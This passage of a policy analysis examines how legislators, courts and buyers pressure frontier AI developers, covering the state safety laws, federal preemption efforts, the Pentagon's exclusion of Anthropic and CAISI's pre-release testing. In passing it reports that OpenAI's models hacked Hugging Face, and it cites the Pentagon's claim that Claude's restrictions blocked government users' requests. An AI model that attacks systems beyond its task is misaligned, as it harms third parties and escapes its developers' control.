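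Illinois brought the audits back with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that large developers must give an independent auditor the unredacted versions of their published documents and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The local radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers clarified the audit rules to satisfy Anthropic, among others, and moved the date from 2027 to 2028.

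| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
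| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |

The three laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

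The fines alone will not deter anyone. The developer in the earlier examples, with revenue of $50 billion a year, takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If these laws change its behaviour, it will be because a lawsuit by a state attorney general would bring bad publicity, or because most large companies prefer not to break the law.

### What the companies were already doing

Many of the new duties turn existing promises into law, as legislators in California and New York acknowledged in the laws themselves. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and California's SB 53 both describe safety frameworks as something the major developers had "already voluntarily established". The lawmakers complained that not every developer disclosed enough, or in a consistent form.

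The dates support them. Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, both before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The Seoul commitments came on the same day in May 2024 that the California Senate first passed the bill. Either event could have influenced the frameworks that appeared after that day, but the Seoul commitments are the simpler explanation because the companies that signed them promised to publish exactly such a document. The reports that developers must now publish with each model also resemble something they promised the White House in 2023.

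Other duties were new, at least as general obligations. Developers had not promised to report incidents within a fixed number of days, and no attorney general could sue them for breaking their own frameworks. SB 53 also requires every large developer to share non-public information with the government. Few of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored could show that they did this.

It is therefore hard to name a safety practice that a developer adopted because one of these bills was pending. Some companies may have quietly tightened their procedures, but the larger visible changes were in what they asked legislators to do.

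### Bargaining over the text

SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. In July 2025 the bill still required independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require them. A second Assembly analysis, from September, lists late amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited some reportable incidents to those that had caused harm, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, still opposed it.

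OpenAI changed its position in stages. In March 2025, it asked the White House to protect American developers from "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). That August, with SB 53 pending, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom in a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), to have California accept compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law. The final law includes a narrower version of this idea, allowing a developer to follow a designated federal standard for reporting incidents.

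In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from some liability for catastrophes. Anthropic opposed that bill and supported a rival one with public safety plans and incident reports, according to Fortune (2026). Yet both companies testified in favour of SB 315, which became law (WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). By September OpenAI was endorsing further California bills, including one on biological threats. Forkast, a trade news site, linked these endorsements to OpenAI's embarrassment after its own models hacked Hugging Face.

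The threat of legislation probably helped persuade OpenAI to negotiate, since a company has little reason to negotiate over a bill it expects to fail. But the bills also became less strict. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, under which it faced a ban on risky releases and fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and supported SB 315, under which it faced a fine of $3 million and an audit in 2028. The change in its position probably reflects both a greater willingness to accept regulation and regulation that was easier to accept.

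In the inequality, lobbying reduces *L*, the cost of living under the law. This is often cheaper for a developer than reducing *p* by behaving well, and it does not improve safety. Legislators also did not offer to withdraw a bill in return for good behaviour. Developers could not have prevented SB 53 by agreeing to more testing, so the bill gave them no particular reason to agree.

### When a developer wants the law

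A law can solve the free-rider problem that weakened the European industry agreements. A developer that already publishes a framework and pays for outside testing bears most of the cost of complying. If a law makes its rivals do the same, they lose the advantage of skipping these steps. This may partly explain Anthropic's support, alongside its stated concern about catastrophic risks.

The other attraction is uniformity. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism": large states copy one another's laws until they create a de facto national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline. If states copy the California model, a developer is less likely to have to comply with 50 different state laws, one of which might revive SB 1047.

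The prospect of a law does not threaten a developer that wants the law passed. Suppose the law costs the developer $30 million a year to follow but saves it $50 million by preventing a patchwork of state rules. *L* is then minus $20 million. If refusing to cooperate with an oversight body made the law more likely, the developer would gain by refusing.

The developer may still fear a stricter law. OpenAI could welcome SB 53 and fear a ban on risky releases, so the useful threat is now that the next bill will go further. Illinois has made that threat more believable by restoring the audits that California and New York dropped. Amending an existing law is also easier than starting again. But passing a modest law lets politicians say that they have dealt with the problem, and they may then lose interest for several years.

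Congress could also use a reward as a lever. Developers want uniform rules, so legislators could offer to replace state laws with a single federal rule on the condition that developers accept mandatory testing.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. Republicans in Congress tried to do this for AI and failed, then tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That month, President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (WLF, 2026, the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation). In December he issued an executive order against state AI laws. California was the most exposed because it had enacted more of them since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*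 (2025).

Six months after the order, the states were regulating AI more than before (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). When Illinois passed its law in July, the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws. Wilson Sonsini thought the Illinois law might be more open to challenge because of its audit provisions.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that came closer to a workable deal. It would create a federal framework and block state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A three-year block passed in 2027 could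 still be in force when the first Illinois audits are due.

By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden the state laws. On 2 December a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating whether it should (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since the executive order, argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). If EPIC is right, developers who want an override need Congress to act.

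An override would matter little to an oversight body if a strong federal law replaced the state ones, but federal threats against technology companies have a poor record. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code covering seven rights over personal data, and Obama promised to work with Congress to enact its principles. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how the administration drafted a bill in 2015 that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce, but found no sponsor for it in Congress. Industry called the bill a barrier to innovation, while consumer groups called it full of loopholes and objected that it would override stronger state laws.

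A company that had ignored the voluntary code for those three years would have escaped the threatened law anyway. The Obernolte-Trahan draft faces a similar attack from two sides, because a compromise that developers accept is likely to disappoint the safety groups whose support it needs. The important difference is that states have already passed laws on frontier AI, so developers would still have legal duties if a federal bill failed.

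### Campaign money and the midterms

Companies can also make legislators afraid to carry out a threat to regulate. Backers including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman pledged more than $100 million to fight state regulation, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds. This sum is small for the industry but very large for a state legislator, who may worry about becoming a target even if the money is never spent. OpenAI could praise a state law while one of its founders helped pay for a campaign against state laws in general. A legislator judging how hard the industry would fight had reason to give the money more weight than the praise.

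The elections of November 2026 made this less frightening. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well. The article also concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although the issue of AI seemed to have decided few races.

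Investors also appear to have reacted to the prospect of AI rules. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). That is far more than any fine in the state laws, and such a loss matters to a developer preparing to sell shares. But share prices also respond to taxes, electricity policy and many other things an election changes, so the fall is a very rough measure of how much investors fear AI rules.

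President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, expects the veto threat to push Congress towards lighter rules, which he favours. A light federal law that overrode state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. If Congress and the president cannot agree, the state laws survive, and other states may copy them. Klaassen and her co-authors think the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

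Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new majority to do both on AI. A committee could ask a developer under oath why it had turned away government testers. For an oversight body, this is a quicker and more believable threat than a new law, and a committee can aim it at one company.

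### What an enacted law leaves unchecked

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how well they are following it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted this. It pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

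*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more hopeful. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. But it lists many questions that California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort important incident reports from trivial ones. The state also needs more people and organisations able to check what developers claim. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they have inside knowledge but are also close to the system they describe.

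The late bargaining made a large difference to the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California unless its models had also deceived the company in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request whenever this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that this definition excluded the attack.

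The public will learn little from the reports that developers do file. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. Those totals could show whether developers are reporting anything, but not which developers had incidents.

The most useful part of SB 53 for a testing body without sanctions is probably the rule that a large developer must disclose, by the day it releases a new model, how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. The developer can still refuse to let evaluators in, but a misleading disclosure could bring a lawsuit. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, lawmakers and campaigners spent months trying to get this information from the company. However, SB 53 does not require developers to name the evaluators, so the UK AI Security Institute or its American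 counterpart might still have to announce for itself that a developer had turned it away.

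## Government purchasing: the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Governments can also put conditions on what they buy. They usually need no new law to do this, because a customer can choose its supplier and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. An agency that buys AI can therefore require what a testing institute can only request, such as access to a model before use, a safety report or prompt notice of an incident.

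In the United States, different officials control the tools that purchasing provides:

| Tool | What the buyer does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Admits only suppliers and products that meet a standard | The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a list of approved vendors, and the officials who grant security clearances |
| Contract terms | Writes duties and permissions into the agreement | The agency that buys the product, within government-wide rules |
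| Audits and tests | Checks the product, or the agency's own use of it | The agency's security staff and its inspector general |
| Termination | Ends a contract | The agency that signed it |
| Exclusion | Bars a supplier from future contracts and sometimes from subcontracts | Agency officials through the ordinary debarment process, and some department heads under supply-chain laws |

These tools can form their own pyramid, from a buyer's question about a test result up to exclusion. An oversight body has none of these tools, but it can write the standard that buyers use them to enforce. CAISI, the American testing body, is well placed to do so because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. NIST cannot fine anyone either, but one of its voluntary documents became compulsory for federal agencies within three years.

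### How a voluntary framework became compulsory

Liu traces how this happened in cybersecurity. In 2013, after a series of large data breaches, an executive order told NIST to write a framework for managing the risk of cyberattacks. The framework, published in 2014, gave organisations a common vocabulary and sorted their work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Congress passed a law that year confirming NIST's role but keeping the framework voluntary.

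Federal law already made each agency's chief information officer responsible for its information security and required its inspector general to audit that security every year. In 2016 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Department of Homeland Security reorganized the audit measures to match the framework's five functions. Inspectors general were then measuring agencies against the framework before anyone had ordered the agencies to use it.

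That order, issued in 2017, gave agencies 90 days to report how they were managing their cyber risks and putting the framework into practice. OMB could flag or cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly, and agency heads were personally responsible for the results. Procurement rules then extended the framework to government contractors. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states also reward companies whose security follows a recognised standard, such as the NIST framework, by giving them a legal defence against data breach lawsuits.

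The framework is still voluntary for most private firms, including those that run power grids and other critical infrastructure. But Liu thinks the government could repeat the process for AI, because it is already a major customer and its approval helps a developer sell to states, cities and companies. CAISI could write a testing standard, auditors could adopt it, and OMB could make agencies buy only from developers that meet it.

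This approach will probably be harder to use with AI. OMB's budget threat worked on agencies, which cannot leave the government, but a developer can decide not to sell to it. The framework was also easy to adopt because it has no pass mark, whereas a testing standard for frontier models would be useful only if some models could fail it. Finally, companies had their own reasons to guard against hackers, so some of the private adoption that Liu credits to government audits and budgets would probably have happened anyway. AI developers have less to gain from preventing harms that mostly fall on other people.

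The process can also be too slow. Three years passed between the framework's publication and the order that required agencies to use it, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time. But the two audit bodies made their 2016 change without legislation, so officials could take the first steps quickly if they wanted to.

### What federal AI contracts ask for

Federal rules on buying AI have so far required little safety testing. OMB issued two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives a benefit, before they use it. M-25-22, which covers purchasing, deals largely with competition, data rights and dependence on a single vendor. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, directs agencies to include requirements on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for large language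 models.

None of the three requires a developer to submit an unreleased model to an outside body for testing of dangerous abilities. The agency must do the testing, and the tests concern its own use of the system, so a model could pass every test for sorting benefit claims and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

The Pentagon's main contract rule of 2026 restricts what developers may forbid. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract through which his department buys AI services must allow "any lawful use", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). (The administration now calls the department the Department of War.)

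The same court order shows that the military already gets some of the access that testing institutes want. Department staff and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, before the department uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The company also went through 18 months of vetting to get a security clearance for its facilities.

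All this happened without an AI safety law, because Anthropic wanted the business. But the tests are meant to show whether a model suits military work, and they need only happen before the military uses it, which may be long after its public release. A developer that wants such contracts may also be more reluctant to refuse the government's voluntary review of unreleased models.

### The dispute over Claude

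American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would control weapons without a person deciding to fire.

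That autumn the two sides began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if it believed someone had crossed its red lines. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, later defended this reasoning in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*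 (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders when it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool they depend on.

Anthropic argued that it knew the limits of its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law offered too little protection. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic told the court that it could not see how the military used Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the military had installed it.

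On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from the government. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, by the law firm Venable, reports that some senators called the two threats together incoherent, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable.

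Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

### Two laws, two courts

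The Pentagon then sent Anthropic two letters, each relying on a different law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The first letter used section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces, which lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if an adversary might use its products for sabotage. The second used section 4713 of the procurement laws, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act. Anthropic had to challenge the first in a federal trial court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

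On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. GSA restored Anthropic's products to civilian agencies a week later. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

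These rulings conflicted less than the headlines suggested, because Lin had decided that Anthropic would probably win, while the D.C. Circuit took no position on who should win. It agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and sped up the case. At oral argument in May, however, two of the three judges doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgement of the risk, while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised his decision (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

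Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had used section 3252 beyond its purpose. By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access models the military was running. It accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, but argued that it could not trust the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

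The administration was divided. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company had done what the government asked. The next day Michael replied on social media that the Pentagon and the defence industry still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). He could say this because Lin's ruling did not cover the second designation.

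On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in keeping Claude in its systems. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the majority's reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because Anthropic supports AI regulation.

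The military and its contractors therefore cannot use Claude in the department's work, but the ban on its use by the rest of the government is not in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

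### What exclusion costs

The contract was small for Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In March Anthropic was on track for annual revenue of almost $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026), so the contract made up about 0.5% of it. The share has probably shrunk since, because revenue had more than doubled within a few months and the government's lawyers later cited reports of further growth.

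The larger loss comes from other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's value and a tenth of the annual revenue expected in March. Anthropic made this estimate as a litigant and assumed that every measure would stay in force. Lin blocked most of them within a month, but Anthropic still said in September that the designation had cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation before its share sale (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

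There is some evidence that the damage spread. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

The law did not require contractors to stop using Claude entirely. In the California case, government lawyers accepted that contractors could use Claude for their other customers. They also accepted that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool to write software for the military, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately. Microsoft decided that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. After the September ruling, however, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's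 products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Switching suppliers may be cheaper than proving that Claude was never used on a military project.

This makes exclusion a far stronger lever in the inequality than the loss of a contract. If a request costs a developer $100 million and exclusion would cost it $2 billion in sales, a quarter of which is profit, exclusion would reduce its profit by $500 million. The developer should then comply if refusing raises the chance of exclusion by more than 20 percentage points. As in the earlier example, even the certain loss of a $200 million contract alone would not deter refusal.

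Anthropic refused despite a public deadline, a minister with the power to carry out his threat and a possible loss in the billions. It told the court that giving up the two restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". For Anthropic, *c* evidently included far more than money. Agreeing might also have driven away staff and customers who had chosen the company for its stance on safety.

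A developer also has no reason to comply if it expects to be punished either way, and it is unclear whether agreeing would have protected Anthropic. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that it would. But the government later told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, and Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have been enough.

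The threat may have worked better on other companies. By September the military was using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and the Pentagon had told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised the same concerns. But these companies might have accepted the terms even if they hadn't seen what happened to Anthropic.

### The limits on retaliation

A government may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but the First Amendment forbids it to use its contracts to punish criticism. Under the test that Lin applied, the company must show that it said something the Constitution protects, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

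When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts apply a more lenient test that balances the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that this test did not apply, because the government had gone beyond ending a contract and ordered private companies not to deal with Anthropic. She added that the government would have lost even under this test.

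Lin's evidence came largely from officials' own words. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was being hostile through the press. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited an incident in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

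The D.C. Circuit's majority treated the same dispute as a disagreement over a contract. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could choose a supplier that offered better terms, but they disagreed about why it had excluded Anthropic and how much a judge should defer to the military's account of the danger. Anthropic argues that if the September ruling stands, American companies risk punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

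A purchasing rule on AI testing would probably be upheld under either court's approach if officials wrote it in advance, applied it to every supplier and connected it to the product they were buying. An agency would have a weaker case if it dropped a developer a week after the developer's chief executive mocked the testers in an interview. Giving the company notice and a chance to reply would also strengthen the agency's case, much as the Administrative Conference recommended for damaging press releases. Lin thought this would have helped the Pentagon, because Anthropic could have explained before the designation that it had no way to switch off a deployed model.

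A rule that covered a developer's private business would be harder to defend. Congress did pass one that bars contractors from using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, even in work unrelated to the government. Venable noted that Hegseth's order to contractors resembled the Huawei ban but lacked a comparable statute, and Lin later found that the order exceeded Hegseth's legal powers. An agency would probably need authorization from Congress to bar its contractors from using untested models for any purpose.

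### The buyer's own dependence

Exclusion also hurts the government, especially when it has few suppliers to choose from. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The military kept using it in operations in Iran after the designation, and Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying his department for up to six months. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that removing Claude would be "painful for all involved".

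The rest of the government did not want to lose Anthropic either. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, was starting to use it. Lin cited these dealings as evidence that the government did not truly regard Anthropic as a saboteur. The dealings also gave the company reason to doubt that its exclusion would be complete or permanent.

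The Pentagon has since come to depend less on Anthropic. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's mission-control software, one of the most important military uses of Claude, had switched months earlier. Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake to rely on a single model because the leading company can change from month to month.

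He also said that soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had a strong interest in presenting the change as painless. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less satisfied with the military's tools. The official, who paid for Claude at home, said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes there, because the government systems lacked features such as the ability to build AI agents.

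A buyer with three good suppliers can exclude one and still buy from the other two, so the Pentagon's next threat will be more believable than its first. Having several suppliers would also help an agency enforce a testing standard against a single uncooperative developer. It would not help if every frontier developer refused the same test, because the agency would then have to give in or do without the best models. A smaller group of developers can more easily refuse together, although each would be tempted to agree to the test and take the others' contracts.

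### Who chooses the standard

The Pentagon used its buying power to remove a developer's restrictions. Anthropic described these as safety measures based on what its tests showed the model could not do reliably, while the Pentagon said the restrictions were themselves dangerous. Katsas accepted the Pentagon's view and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. People who care about safety can disagree about which risk is greater, but the Pentagon enforced its own view through the contract.

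An oversight body would supply only the standard, and somebody else would decide whether to apply it. CAISI answers to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who declared his trust in Anthropic one day before the Pentagon repeated that the company was a security risk. The Commerce Department could not rely on the Pentagon's contracts to enforce a testing standard. The cybersecurity framework succeeded partly because it was adopted by OMB, which oversees individual departments and controls their budgets. But OMB works for the president, and in one afternoon a president ordered every agency to drop Anthropic.

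The dispute may also make developers less candid. Anthropic had told a customer that its model was not ready for a particular use, the kind of information testers most need. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professionals from openly debating the technology's risks. Developers that have watched this case may still run the same tests, but they have a new reason to withhold unwelcome results if a large customer might treat disclosure as defiance.

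## Voluntary pre-release review in the United States under Executive Order 14409

The US government relies on developers' consent to examine models before their release, whereas the Pentagon used its contracts to decide how the military could use a model it had already bought. Pre-release review happens through two overlapping arrangements. CAISI tests models under agreements that date back to 2024, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate voluntary review scheme led by security agencies.

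### CAISI's agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the first developers to sign agreements with it. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms.

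The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

This is a lot of work for CAISI, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in.

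OpenAI has publicly asked the government to strengthen CAISI. It may want a competent federal tester because it takes safety seriously, or because federal testing supports its earlier request that California accept federal frameworks in place of state rules.

### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published detailed results for Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" (NIST). CAISI later rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model (NIST). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*).

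CAISI has been less open about the companies that cooperate with it. The May announcement gave the number of evaluations but no results. In late 2024, however, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it published the results of tests it ran with the British institute on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

An innocent explanation for the difference is that CAISI does not risk losing access when it criticises Chinese models that anyone can download, whereas an American developer that shares an unreleased model expects discretion. A political explanation is that reports ranking American models ahead help a department that promotes American industry. I suspect both matter. Either way, a developer with an agreement has had little reason to fear a critical public report.

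In June, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put Trump's new order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal story. Congress began asking about the pause in August, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

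### What the order provides

The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a review. It works in four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyberattack and defence, and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
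2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
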